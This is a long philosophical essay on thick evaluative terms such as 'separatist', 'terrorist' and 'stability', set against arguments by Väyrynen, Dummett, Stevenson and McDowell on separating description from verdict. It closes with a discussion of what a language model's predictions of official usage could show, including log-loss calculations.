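When Oscar Wilde sued the Marquess of Queensberry for libel in 1895, the defence asked him whether he considered a short story blasphemous. Wilde was willing to call the story "disgusting" and "horrible", but he answered that "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine." *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials* (Väyrynen, 2009) uses refusals like this one to argue against the semantic view. The argument requires only that somebody find the term objectionable, which can happen with almost any thick term. Many Catalans who want independence, for example, object to "separatist".

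Väyrynen's main example is "chaste". People who reject Catholic sexual morality won't praise an unmarried couple as chaste, but they are also reluctant to say that the couple is not chaste. If praise were part of what "chaste" literally asserts, they should think "the couple is chaste" is false and be happy to deny it. Väyrynen infers that the praise is not part of the literal claim.

The same test works on "separatist" where the word is hostile. Suppose that a politician in Madrid calls a Catalan mayor a *separatista*, and that a reporter sees nothing wrong with wanting independence. The reporter won't repeat the accusation, but may also hesitate over these sentences:

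- "He is not a separatist."
- "Is he a separatist?"
- "If he is a separatist, he will stay away from the ceremony."

None of the three sentences states that the mayor wants independence, but each suggests that wanting it would be to his discredit. Putting a sentence into a denial, question or conditional normally removes the speaker's commitment to what it asserts. Someone who says "if it rains, we'll cancel the match" hasn't said that it will rain. The disapproval comes through in all three sentences, so by Väyrynen's reasoning it was never part of the assertion.

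The reporter could still say, "He isn't a 'separatist', because there's nothing wrong with wanting your own state." Linguists call this metalinguistic negation, in which a speaker objects to the wording without disputing the facts. For example, someone who says "He's not rich, he's filthy rich" isn't denying that the man has money.

On Väyrynen's account, an individual speaker can't opt out of a verdict conveyed by use. Someone who says "lewd" conveys disapproval of sexual display even without intending to, so the reporter can't make *separatista* neutral by privately meaning no harm. But the reporter can still admit that the description is true of the mayor. On the semantic view, anyone who sees nothing bad in wanting independence would have to say that Spain contains no *separatistas*, because they think nobody who fits the description deserves the condemnation. That conclusion is awkward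 because millions of people in Spain have voted for parties that want independence.

Kyle explains differently why people avoid the denials. "Smith is not happy" usually conveys that Smith is unhappy, which is a stronger claim than the sentence literally makes. Similarly, "not chaste" conveys "unchaste", and people who reject the whole scale don't want to place anyone at either end. Wilde may have avoided saying that the story was not blasphemous because this would have suggested that it was somewhat reverent. The reluctance should disappear once the speaker removes the suggestion, and it seems to. Someone who rejects the Catholic view can say, "Smith is not chaste, but neither is he unchaste."

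This explanation fits the Catalan denial quite well, since in Madrid "he is not a separatist" suggests that the mayor is loyal to Spain. It can't explain any reluctance over the question or the conditional, because neither contains "not". Kyle answers that people are less reluctant to use conditionals, and that someone playing devil's advocate may not be reluctant at all. He may be right about "chaste", but nobody in this exchange had counted how often people are reluctant to use such sentences.

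### Eklund's objection

Väyrynen extended his argument in a 2013 book, using "lewd" as the main example. Eklund (2014) reviews the book in *Thickness and Evaluation* and objects that the argument would also apply to "good". He imagines someone who thinks that talk of good and bad belongs to a defective ideology, and who would replace both words with others inspired by Nietzsche. This person wouldn't say that giving to charity is good, deny that it is, ask whether it is, or reason from the assumption that it is. If such refusals show that "lewd" does not have an evaluative meaning, they show the same about "good", and hardly anyone would accept that.

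Eklund thinks it more natural to say that "good" carries two evaluations. One is part of its meaning, and the other is the speaker's approval of that whole way of valuing things, conveyed by using the word without reservation. If "good" carries both, Väyrynen can't rule out the same combination for thick terms just because a single evaluation would be simpler.

Eklund's proposal fits official vocabulary better than either of the simpler views. A minister who calls gunmen terrorists both condemns them and endorses his government's way of separating legitimate from illegitimate violence. An editor can also condemn the gunmen without endorsing that way of drawing the line. The semantic view alone would make this editor look inconsistent, while the pragmatic view alone has trouble explaining why "a terrorist, and not bad in any way" sounds so strange.

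The review also raises a problem for any test based on "good in a way". Almost everything is good in some way if being good for an evil purpose counts. Showing that a word entails "good in a way" may therefore show very little about whether the word is evaluative, unless the ways that count are restricted. Kyle restricts the ways that count by context, but he doesn't fully specify the relevant contexts.

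### "A terrorist, and rightly so"

A more direct test is to combine the word with the opposite verdict, as in "a terrorist, and rightly so", and see whether the sentence still makes sense. The American screenwriter Ben Hecht came close to this in May 1947, when he published a newspaper advertisement headed "Letter to the Terrorists of Palestine" that praised Jewish militants for their attacks on British rule. If people can use "terrorist" in praise, condemnation may not be part of the word's meaning.

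Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, examines this kind of argument and rejects it, although it would support his own position. One of his examples is a plea not to change American football, "this beautiful and brutal game", where "brutal" seems to be praise. He argues that some apparent cases don't show the variation on which the argument depends, and that rival accounts can explain the rest equally well. Hecht's headline is weak evidence for the same reason. He may have used "terrorists" literally and approved of them, or he may have been defiantly repeating the British government's word, in which case the headline works only because the word condemns.

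What people leave unsaid is also poor evidence. Väyrynen points out in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* that a speaker may withhold a term that applies because using it would mislead. This is another reason not to read much into an editor's avoidance of "terrorist".

Philosophers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about such sentences. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) instead recruited 868 adults online, all native English speakers, and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training on what "contradict" means. Participants read sentences in which a speaker conveyed something and then took it back, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." They rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

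The two researchers tested six negative thick terms and six positive ones. For comparison, they included conversational implicatures, which should be easy to take back, and entailments, which should not.

| What the speaker conveys and then takes back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation (the chocolate is good value, so we should buy it) | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that a word usually carries ("some" of the cookies, so not all) | 3.04 |
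| The verdict of a positive thick term such as "friendly" | 5.98 for behaviour, 6.22 for character |
| The verdict of a negative thick term such as "rude" | 7.29 for behaviour, 7.21 for character |
| An entailment (it is a couch, so it is furniture) | 7.33 |

As a group, the thick terms scored slightly but significantly below the entailments and far above the implicatures. This result counts against the claim that verdicts are conversational implicatures, the form of the pragmatic view that Väyrynen defends in his book. It counts less against other pragmatic accounts because, as Willemsen and Reuter note, a verdict could also be hard to take back if speakers presuppose it, or if a convention attaches it to the word without making it part of the literal claim.

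Neither side had predicted the gap between praise and blame. Negative terms scored about the same as entailments, while positive terms scored about a point lower. When the terms described behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05 and "honest" 5.12, close to the middle of the scale. One explanation is that people can more easily think of someone who was honest when they should have kept quiet than of justified cruelty. Another is that condemning somebody does harm, so people are unwilling to let a speaker call someone cruel and then take it back. In that case, the high ratings for negative terms partly measure disapproval of the speaker.

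If official terms follow the same pattern, the condemnation in "terrorist" should be harder to take back than the approval in "stability". The experiment can't confirm this because Willemsen and Reuter tested no political terms. They also deliberately left out words whose verdicts many people reject, which are the words Väyrynen's argument depends on.

A speaker can also be committed to a condemnation without being committed to advice. Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy* describes a follow-up with Judith Martens in which participants read that Sally called Jim's behaviour cruel but added that she wasn't saying he should have acted differently. They found little contradiction in this, even less than with the implicatures. Yet when Sally was deciding what to do and wrote down that an option would be cruel, participants took this to count strongly against it. The word gives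 people a reason when they are deciding what to do, but it doesn't commit them to a recommendation. Someone can therefore condemn people as terrorists without having settled what anyone should do about them.

In a commentary published with Willemsen's article, the philosopher Bianca Cepollaro doubts that such experiments can decide between the theories. Defenders of the semantic view can say that people resolve an apparent contradiction by reading the word non-literally, while defenders of the pragmatic view can say that a verdict that almost always accompanies a word becomes hard to separate from it. Both explanations fit the intermediate scores, but each adds a mechanism that would need its own test.

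### Dummett's two rules

In *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), the British philosopher Michael Dummett gave an account that doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. He held that the use of a word involves both the grounds on which people apply it and the conclusions they draw from applying it. His example was "Boche", an old French insult for a German. Its application rule allows a speaker to call any German a Boche. Its consequence rule allows the speaker to conclude that a Boche is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans.

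With both rules in place, a speaker can reason as follows:

1. Karl is German.
2. So Karl is a Boche (by the application rule).
3. So Karl is cruel (by the consequence rule).

The word "Boche" lets a speaker infer that someone is cruel from the fact that they are German, though neither statement contains the word. Without it, the speaker would have to assert openly that Germans are cruel, and somebody could then ask for evidence. Logicians call an addition to a language non-conservative if it lets people derive conclusions that they could previously state but not derive.

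"Separatist", in its hostile use, has the same structure:

- **Application rule:** a person is a separatist if they want a territory to leave the state that governs it.
- **Consequence rule:** a separatist is attacking something that ought to stay whole, and deserves condemnation for it.

Whether the application rule covers someone depends on facts. A party's manifesto may show that it wants only autonomy, or a politician's letters may show that she wants independence, and either discovery can change who counts as a separatist. The verdict is in the consequence rule, which this evidence doesn't change. Two people can read the same letters, agree about what the politician wants, and still disagree about whether to condemn her.

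Some laws set out both rules in writing. In June 2024, China's highest court, its prosecutors and three ministries issued guidelines on punishing supporters of Taiwan's independence as separatists. The acts they list include promoting Taiwan's entry into international organisations that admit only sovereign states, and the maximum penalty is death. India's Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act of 1967 covers support for the secession of any part of India, and advocating secession can bring up to seven years in prison. In either country, evidence about what a defendant did may lead to an acquittal, but it can't show that the act deserves the penalty.

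Facts can partly test the consequence rule, because people often mix predictions into it. "More prone to cruelty than other Europeans" is a factual claim, and comparing how people behave could show that it is false. Similarly, someone might conclude from the word "separatist" that a civil war is coming. Norway left its union with Sweden peacefully in 1905, and Czechoslovakia divided peacefully at the start of 1993, so separation doesn't always bring war. A person who learned this could drop the prediction and still condemn separatists for breaking up the country.

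The American philosopher Robert Brandom pointed out that Dummett's rules also explain why Wilde refused the word instead of denying that it applied. Someone who rejects "Boche" can't say that Karl isn't one, since Karl is German and the application rule covers him, but saying that he is one would license the conclusion about cruelty. They object to the step from one rule to the other, so to be consistent they have to avoid using the word.

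The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected that people can understand "Boche" without ever inferring cruelty from it, so following the consequence rule can't be necessary for understanding the word. This is a good objection to Dummett's model as a theory of meaning. But the model can still describe which conclusions a community allows people to draw from a word, and an outsider can learn what those conclusions are without drawing them. Another difficulty is that some philosophers doubt that every thick term has an application rule as free of judgement as the one for "Boche".

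### Stevenson on changing the criteria

Kyle, Väyrynen and Dummett mostly describe how a word works at one time. An older paper, *Persuasive Definitions* (1938) by the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, explains how a word can keep its verdict while its criteria change. Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People there admired those qualities, so the word came to express admiration. Then somebody announced that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. The listeners kept their admiration for "culture" but directed it at a different group of people.

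Stevenson called this a persuasive definition. It gives a familiar word new descriptive criteria but leaves its emotional force much as it was, and speakers use it, knowingly or not, to redirect people's attitudes. In Dummett's terms, the speaker changes the application rule and keeps the consequence rule.

Stevenson noticed that "real" and "true" often signal a definition of this kind. A recent study of English adjectives by Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, fits his observation. It found that "truly" and "really" often highlight the evaluative side of the word that follows.

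Governments can change a word's criteria by decree. In November 2023, Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist, although no organisation of that name existed. Russians who had learned to condemn "extremists" from reports of bombings now heard the word applied to people who had attacked nobody. In the United States, diplomats had long used "weapon of mass destruction" mainly for nuclear, chemical and biological arms, but federal criminal law also covers ordinary bombs and grenades. In 2015 a jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev of using such a weapon at the Boston Marathon, where two home-made bombs had killed three people. The American example fits Stevenson's account less well, because the statute may have been broad more because of jurisdiction and sentencing than because of anyone's attitudes.

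It can be hard to tell a persuasive definition from a disagreement about facts. Turkish officials who kept calling the PKK separatist may have doubted that its aims had changed. But if they had widened the word to cover demands for autonomy, even proof that the change was sincere would not count against the label.

A word's verdict sometimes changes when the criteria for applying the word change. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson called a word's emotive meaning "independent" to the extent that it survives changes in the word's descriptive meaning, and "dependent" to the extent that it follows them. If a state calls enough harmless people extremists, its citizens may stop finding the word alarming. The verdict can also change while the description stays the same. The Daily Mail introduced "suffragette" in 1906 to belittle women who campaigned militantly for the vote, but the campaigners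 adopted it as a term of pride and later used it as the title of their newspaper.

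## Whether the description can be separated from the verdict

The history of "suffragette" suggests that a loaded word has two parts, a description that determines which cases it covers and a verdict that people attach to those cases. If so, someone could in principle learn the description without the verdict. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), and philosophers still disagree about how much his argument shows.

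### McDowell's outsider

McDowell imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who has no sense of what the community admires in it. The outsider hears people apply the word to various acts and tries to work out which acts they will apply it to next. McDowell doubted that the outsider could succeed. Philosophers call his reasoning the disentangling argument, and with "cruel" as the example it runs roughly as follows:

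1. Suppose that "cruel" consists of a description and a verdict, and that the description alone picks out exactly the cruel acts.
2. Then an outsider could learn to apply "cruel" to new cases from the description, without grasping why anyone objects to cruelty.
3. No outsider could do that.
4. So no purely descriptive condition picks out exactly the cruel acts.
5. The best explanation is that cruel acts share no pattern that anyone could state in purely descriptive words. This claim is called shapelessness.
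6. So the description and the verdict in "cruel" are inseparable.

The claim about outsiders rests mostly on examples, several of which appear in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* (2014). Margaret Little observed that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while causing the pain of a spinal tap need not be. Simon Kirchin described a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it could be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing could be kinder. Each new fact can reverse the classification, and the list of such facts has no obvious end.

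Two acts that are alike in every descriptive respect can't differ in cruelty. Philosophers call this supervenience. It requires some descriptive difference between any cruel act and any act that isn't cruel, but McDowell pointed out that it doesn't require the cruel acts to resemble one another descriptively. Chess offers a rough parallel. Whether White is winning depends entirely on the position and whose move it is, but winning positions may look nothing alike to someone who doesn't know about checkmate.

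Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that McDowell never made the argument in the form others credit to him. McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, whom he read as holding that people detect a value-free feature of the world and add an attitude to it. He meant his doubts to cover "good" and "wrong" as much as "cruel", and he didn't distinguish thick terms from thin ones. Later philosophers, including Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam, turned his remarks into a more ambitious argument about how the meanings of thick terms are built, and most of the problems begin with that argument.

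### Separable words that would still defeat an outsider

The argument best fits Hare's account of thick terms, which Roberts illustrates with "tactful". On this account, an act is tactful if it has some descriptive feature T and is good because it has T. Hare also held that anyone who judges an act good for having T must judge every other act with T good. The description alone therefore determines which acts count as tactful, and an outsider who could recognise T would apply the word perfectly. If outsiders can't apply it this way, Hare was wrong about "tactful".

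But a word can have two separate parts even if the verdict affects which cases it covers. Simon Blackburn imagined people who say "fat" with a sneer. They might not use the sneering word for the tenor Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him, so an outsider who looked only at body size would sometimes misapply it. Yet the word plainly consists of a description and an attitude. Roberts adds that the exceptions must not follow a rule that anyone could write down. If these people exempted only great tenors, the outsider could learn "fat, and not a great tenor", and that description alone would again determine which cases the word covers.

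Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that the description in a thick term may be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two patterns of analysis from their paper. In the first, a distribution of goods is just if it is good and has certain features that make any distribution with them good, but the meaning of "just" doesn't specify those features. An outsider who knows only this can tell that the word applies to distributions, but not which ones. In the second, the description itself contains a further evaluation. For example, a courageous act involves accepting a risk of harm for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, so people need a view about which goals are good before they can tell whether an act fits the description.

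Roberts concludes that the disentangling argument defeats only analyses like Hare's. Blackburn, Elstein and Hurka can all agree that outsiders would fail and still divide the word into parts. She also constructs an analysis in which the features that make acts tactful share no descriptive pattern, but "tactful" still breaks down into a general description plus "good", so shapelessness doesn't imply inseparability.

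To show that the description and the verdict are inseparable, a philosopher also has to claim that calling an act tactful is in itself an evaluation, and isn't a way of calling the act good. Roberts treats this as a commitment that defenders of inseparability take on, and it is a large one. Applied to "terrorist", it would mean that someone could evaluate a man by calling him a terrorist and still leave open whether he had done anything bad. A philosopher can hold that view, but then needs another explanation of why "he is a terrorist, and he's not bad in any way" sounds so odd.

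Blackburn also had a moral reason for wanting the description and the verdict to be separable. He thought that some people who call adult women "cute" are admiring an infantile, unthreatening manner, and that nobody could criticise this admiration if it could not be separated from the description. Catalans who object to "separatist" similarly keep the description and reject the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that defenders of inseparability can reply that a thick term still implies a rough description, and that a critic can deny that anything fitting it deserves the admiration. In political argument, that would give the critic most of what they wanted.

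### "Terrorist" and "stability" in two parts

An analysis of "terrorist" in the style of Elstein and Hurka might define a terrorist as someone who commits terrorism, and then define terrorism like this:

- An act is terrorism if and only if it is violence, or a threat of violence, for a political end; it is wrong; and it has certain features (not specified), to do with whom it targets, who carries it out and whom it is meant to frighten, that make any such violence wrong.

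People can agree on this meaning and fill in the unspecified features differently. Someone who thinks political violence is wrong when it targets people who take no part in fighting may not count the attack on the Rangers' camp in Karachi. Someone who thinks private groups may never take up arms against a state will count it. A third, who objects most to deliberately spreading fear, may want to include some government actions. All three could agree about everything that happened in Karachi, disagree about whether the noun applies, and still be using English correctly.

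On Hare's simpler kind of analysis, calling an act terrorism would mean that it meets a fixed set of criteria, such as those of the Global Terrorism Database, and is bad because it meets them. The French Resistance is a hard case for this analysis. Its members sabotaged railways and assassinated German officers for a political end, and these acts would probably meet the database's criteria if its records went back that far. The German occupiers called them terrorists, but few people would now. On Hare's account, anyone who accepts the criteria but refuses to use the word for the Resistance must point to a descriptive difference between it and the groups they condemn.

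Governments have sometimes written such a difference down. The Arab Convention for the Suppression of Terrorism, which Arab League states adopted in 1998, exempts armed struggle against foreign occupation, but not acts that harm the territorial integrity of an Arab state. These exceptions follow a rule that an outsider can read, whereas in Blackburn's example of Pavarotti they depend on whom the speaker admires. A ministry with a list of exceptions may use "terrorist" much as Hare described, even if ordinary speakers use it more as Elstein and Hurka would expect.

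People can discuss the same subject without sharing a verdict on it, which is a further reason not to treat the evaluative clause as part of what everyone means by the word. Elstein and Hurka's analysis seems to explain why people with rival theories of justice are discussing one subject, since they are all asking which features make a distribution good. But Väyrynen points out that Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, is contemptuous of justice and still seems to be discussing the same thing as its admirers. Likewise, the nineteenth-century anarchists who accepted the label "terrorist" were arguing with the police about the same bombings, so shared condemnation can't have given the two sides their common subject.

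"Stability" needs a different analysis, because the evaluation, if there is one, selects what has to persist:

- A country is stable if and only if certain features of its political order (not specified) are worth keeping, and those features persist or return after a disturbance.

This makes sense of some official statements that otherwise look absurd. In 1977 James Chace, an American writer on foreign policy, explained that Washington had tried to destabilise Chile's elected Marxist government because it was determined to seek stability. His explanation is consistent if "stability" meant only the arrangements Washington thought worth keeping.

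The analysis fits ordinary English less well. If "stable" meant that features worth keeping persist, then "the country is stable, and that isn't good in any way" would be a contradiction, and it isn't. When political scientists call a country stable, they seem to mean only that the features they have in mind persist, whether or not those features are worth keeping.

### Whether the cases must share a pattern

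Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked shapelessness directly in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Their opponents were moral particularists, who deny that general principles connect descriptions of acts with moral judgements about them. The argument from learnability, which is the better known of their two main arguments, goes roughly like this:

1. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples.
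2. They then apply those words to new cases, and they often agree about them.
3. They could do this only if the examples shared a pattern that a finite mind can pick up.
4. What people have to go on, in learning and in applying the words, is descriptive information.
5. So the cases share a descriptive pattern, even if nobody has managed to state it.

The three philosophers use a broken promise to illustrate how new descriptive information changes a moral judgement. Someone hears that a promise was broken and judges the act wrong. They then learn that breaking it saved a life and decide that it was right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they return to their original judgement.

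A learner can't predict the next label from labelled examples alone. Twenty attacks can each be labelled as terrorism or not, which gives 2²⁰ possible labellings, just over a million. After a learner has seen the correct labels for 15 attacks, 32 labellings of all 20 remain possible, and 16 of those count the next attack as terrorism. A person or a computer program can do better than a coin toss only by expecting some patterns more than others, for instance that attacks with similar targets will get the same label, and the expectation has to match how people use the word.

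None of this shows that the pattern has to be descriptive. Defenders of shapelessness can accept that cruel acts have something in common and say that it is their cruelty, which Roberts calls an evaluative shape. People do learn about each act through descriptive information, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Every cruel act may be cruel because of its descriptive features even though no set of those features recurs from one act to the next. Joining all the known cases into one long description ("kicking a dog, or teasing a sensitive person, or ...") wouldn't tell a learner which other acts are cruel.

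Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argued that shapelessness violates the platitude that a word applies to something because of how that thing is. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, replies that this argument gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. Roberts admits that nobody has a conclusive argument for or against shapelessness. The examples of cruelty and kindness make it plausible that no short descriptive definition exists, but one may exist that philosophers haven't found.

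Väyrynen supposes for the sake of argument that "cruel" can't be defined in other words, and asks what would follow. It is just as hard to say what painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, and "painful" isn't an evaluative word in the relevant sense. Some anatomical structures keep their role in an animal's development even after a gene involved in producing them is disabled, so biologists may be unable to define such a structure in terms of what underlies it. Even "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define in other words. If Väyrynen is right, the lack of a definition for "cruel" shows at most that the word doesn't reduce to others, and the same may be true of many words that carry no verdict.

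Diplomats have negotiated over a comprehensive convention on terrorism for more than two decades, and the definition has been one of the main obstacles. The particular exceptions that governments ask for are evidence that politics is involved. But the failure to define "terrorist" isn't evidence that the word is a verdict with very little description behind it, just as failing to define "horse" wouldn't be evidence of that about "horse".

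McDowell could accept that shapelessness is widespread. He thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on training in a practice, and that nobody can state the rule in a way that would make sense to someone outside every such practice. Väyrynen answers that most of the philosophers who rely on shapelessness haven't committed themselves to so general a view. Those who have can keep the argument, but it no longer identifies a difficulty specific to values.

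Some terms that look shapeless acquire a clear pattern once people settle on a threshold. Väyrynen asks whether it is selfish to spend £100 on new shoes when the money would do more good as famine relief. The meaning of "selfish" doesn't specify how much more others must stand to gain. If a group settles on an amount, an outsider can identify the selfish choices by comparing the gains. The Global Terrorism Database's two-out-of-three rule is also a threshold. Its researchers could have required all three criteria and listed fewer attacks. Their choice may have reflected a view about what matters, but coders don't need to share that view to classify attacks.

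Roberts suggests that another mark of evaluative words may be that no ruling can end disputes about them. A court can decide that a man counts as a terrorist for sentencing, and people will still argue about whether he really was one. *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* (Väyrynen, 2014) argues that the features behind disputes over words such as "democracy" and "genocide" also occur in many non-evaluative words. One such feature is that a word combines several dimensions. "Terrorist" combines at least the tactic, the victims, the motive and the type of perpetrator, so people could disagree about it indefinitely by weighing these differently, even if none of them were condemning anyone.

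### Putnam on fact and value

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, held that fact and value are "entangled" in words such as "cruel". In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he gave the example of a historian who writes that a monarch was exceptionally cruel, or that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions. The historian is describing and explaining what happened. But a parent who says a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher, and doesn't need to add that he is a bad one. Putnam thought "cruel" could serve both purposes without changing its meaning.

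He challenged philosophers like Hare to state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. "Causing deep suffering" isn't equivalent, because surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain and weren't usually cruel. And someone could very cruelly lead a gifted young person into a dissolute life, to stop them from developing their talent, without causing any obvious pain.

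Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values is useful for some purposes. He objected to treating the distinction as a dichotomy, in which every judgement must be one or the other and value judgements are beyond rational argument. A university can distinguish the sciences from the humanities without being sure where to put archaeology. In a report of the Karachi attack, "three Rangers died" is clearly a fact and "the attack was wicked" is clearly a verdict. "Three terrorists died" is both, but the number of dead is no harder to check.

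Entanglement also doesn't make everyone who uses a thick term right. Putnam's historian could be mistaken about the monarch, whose enemies might have created his reputation. Entanglement doesn't prove that values are part of the world either. Roberts sees no obvious obstacle to holding both that thick terms are inseparable and that nothing really has the properties they ascribe, so there might still be a distinction between facts and values even if inseparability is true.

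Putnam's challenge is easier to meet for some official terms than for others. "Wants this territory to leave the state that governs it" captures the descriptive part of "separatist" quite well without using a synonym. Researchers' criteria for "terrorist" describe that term much better than "causing deep suffering" describes "cruel", but they leave open who has the right to use force, which is at least partly a moral question.

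### Patterns that mention a state's interests

Many official terms follow a pattern that is easy to describe by referring to what the government wants. Russia fought separatists in Chechnya, but in 2008 it recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which had broken away from Georgia, as independent states. Georgia continued to regard their leaders as separatists. An outsider who assumed that Moscow used "separatist" for everyone who wants to leave an existing state would have predicted Russian statements badly. They would have done much better by assuming that the word meant someone who opposes the Russian government's territorial claims.

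One reason to call this pattern descriptive is that people can state it without judging anything. "Moscow claims Chechnya" reports a claim without endorsing it. It also isn't unusual for a word to cover different people depending on who is speaking. "Foreigner" does, and explaining how doesn't require a theory of value. Similarly, a chess spectator can use the idea of checkmate to understand what winning positions have in common without caring who wins.

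McDowell could fairly reply that he was asking whether there is always a feature that exists "independently of anyone's value experience being as it is", and that a pattern in what a government objects to is not independent in that way. The outsider also found the pattern by working out what the word is for, which is what McDowell said an outsider would have to do.

The two sides are answering different questions. The territorial formula supports McDowell's claim about learning, since a learner who ignored the government's concerns would misapply the word. It counts against shapelessness, since the cases share a feature that people can state without approving or disapproving of it. It doesn't settle Williams's question, which was whether someone can fully understand such concerns without sharing them. But for a government's use of "separatist", the description seems separable from the verdict,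 because someone who strongly objects to the territorial claim can use the formula as accurately as someone who strongly supports it.

Such a formula is informative only if people can identify the state's interests without looking at how it uses the word. Territorial claims meet this condition because constitutions, maps and treaties record them. It is less clear whether "stability" does, if it means "the persistence of whatever the authorities want to keep". Sometimes the only evidence that officials regard a small protest as a threat is that they have called it a threat to stability, and in those cases the formula predicts nothing.

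"Terrorist" is harder than "separatist" to define by a state's interests. Defining a terrorist as someone who "uses violence against this state or its friends" would include every enemy soldier and leave out some groups that governments list as terrorist. Israel declared Kach and Kahane Chai, two Jewish extremist movements, to be terrorist organisations in 1994, after a Kach supporter murdered 29 Palestinians in Hebron. The victims were neither Israeli officials nor allies of Israel. One could stretch the definition to cover this case, because Israel had an interest in preventing reprisals, but it is simpler to say that the word's use depends partly on what people do.

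"Reunification" is a better test of whether a word's evaluation affects which cases it covers. In March 1938, Germany annexed Austria through a law on the "reunification" (*Wiedervereinigung*) of Austria with the German Reich. Historians now usually write "annexation" or *Anschluss* ("joining"). On Elstein and Hurka's approach, this might be because "reunification" covers only unions that ought to happen. But descriptive facts might also explain the historians' choice, since German troops had already entered Austria, and Austria had never belonged to the German state founded in 1871.

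Choosing between these explanations requires a case where the speaker opposes a union that meets the descriptive conditions. Margaret Thatcher's reluctant talk of German reunification comes close. It favours the descriptive explanation, though one politician's use of the common name for an event isn't strong evidence.

### What a successful predictor would prove

Philosophers in this dispute have mostly argued about imaginary outsiders. A language model is a real learner whose predictions researchers can score, so they might hope to settle the dispute with one. Suppose a model reads accounts of attacks with the labels removed and predicts, as accurately as an experienced diplomat, which ones Pakistan's government will call terrorism.

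This would show that the government's usage has a pattern that a finite learner can find. It would refute any claim that officials apply the word at random. It would also support Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view that learning requires a pattern, although most defenders of shapelessness already accept that much.

Accurate prediction would not show that the pattern is descriptive, because the model isn't McDowell's outsider. Its training text is full of mourning, praise and denunciation, and it may have learned which attacks officials will call terrorism partly by learning whom they mourn. To create an outsider, developers would have to decide what counts as evaluative language and remove all of it from the training text. Roberts notes that a defender of inseparability would count even "suffering", so the experiment could persuade that philosopher only if the word were removed, which would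 leave very few accounts of violence to learn from.

The dispute is about whether anyone can state what the cases have in common in terms that make sense independently of the word. A trained model doesn't provide such a statement, even though it produces the right answers from several billion numbers and rules for combining them, none of which is a value judgement. If the model counted as a purely descriptive account of the usage, so would a description of the cells in a human brain, and McDowell presumably didn't mean to deny that brains can be described that way.

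Researchers would have stronger evidence if they could extract a short rule from the model, in plain descriptive words, that predicted new cases as well as the model does. Shapelessness would then be very hard to defend for that government's use of the word. Separating approval from other information in the numbers that represent a word wouldn't by itself show which cases the word covers.

A model can also match a government's usage without applying the word correctly. Väyrynen points out that members of a practice can be mistaken about what their own words cover. If Turkish officials were wrong to go on calling the PKK separatist after its aims changed, a model that predicted their usage perfectly would repeat the error. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, McDowell's idea of mastery includes recognising one's own mistakes in using a word, and accurate predictions don't show that a model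 can do this.

A model's failure would prove just as little about McDowell's outsider. A model trained on Russian text from before 2023 might well not have predicted that Russia would ban the "international LGBT movement" as extremist, but neither would many Russians who had used the word all their lives. The model could fail because it had too few examples, or because usage changed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

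Comparing two learners would be more informative. Researchers could give one learner only the tactic, target, casualties, perpetrators and stated aims of each attack, and give the other the same facts plus information about which groups the government condemns for other reasons. If the first assigned a probability of 0.6 to the correct label in a typical case and the second assigned 0.9, their log losses would be about 0.51 and 0.11. A gap of that size across many new cases would mean that knowing the government's attitudes helps to predict the word, as one would expect from McDowell's argument. But a record of what a government condemns is still factual information, so the second learner could use it without condemning anyone. The result would also apply only to the word and government the researchers tested, and the result for "separatist" could easily differ from the result for "terrorist".

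## What prediction can correct in a loaded term

A model might predict "terrorist" where a reporter wrote "militant", or predict that an armed group will attack civilians when the group then spends the year negotiating. Developers can penalise both errors with the same formula, log loss, but the first penalty teaches the model about the reporter's choice of words, while the second teaches it about the group's behaviour.

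### When the target is a word

Imagine a state news agency and an international wire service that report on the same armed groups, all of which attack civilians. The agency writes "terrorist" 90% of the time and "militant" the other 10%. The wire service does the reverse. A learner reads equal amounts of text from each and has to predict which of the two words comes next.

If a learner ignores the source, each word appears half the time in its data. Its best prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, so its log loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. A learner that infers the source correctly gives a probability of 0.9 to that source's usual word, and its average loss is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325.

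The learner can get much of this gain without a byline. Suppose an article has already used "terrorist" once and contains no other clue. The odds are then nine to one that it comes from the agency, so the learner should give "terrorist" a probability of 0.82 the next time a label is due (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Its average loss on that second label is 0.471, if each source picks its words independently in each sentence. A word such as "martyred" elsewhere in the article would help further in identifying the source.

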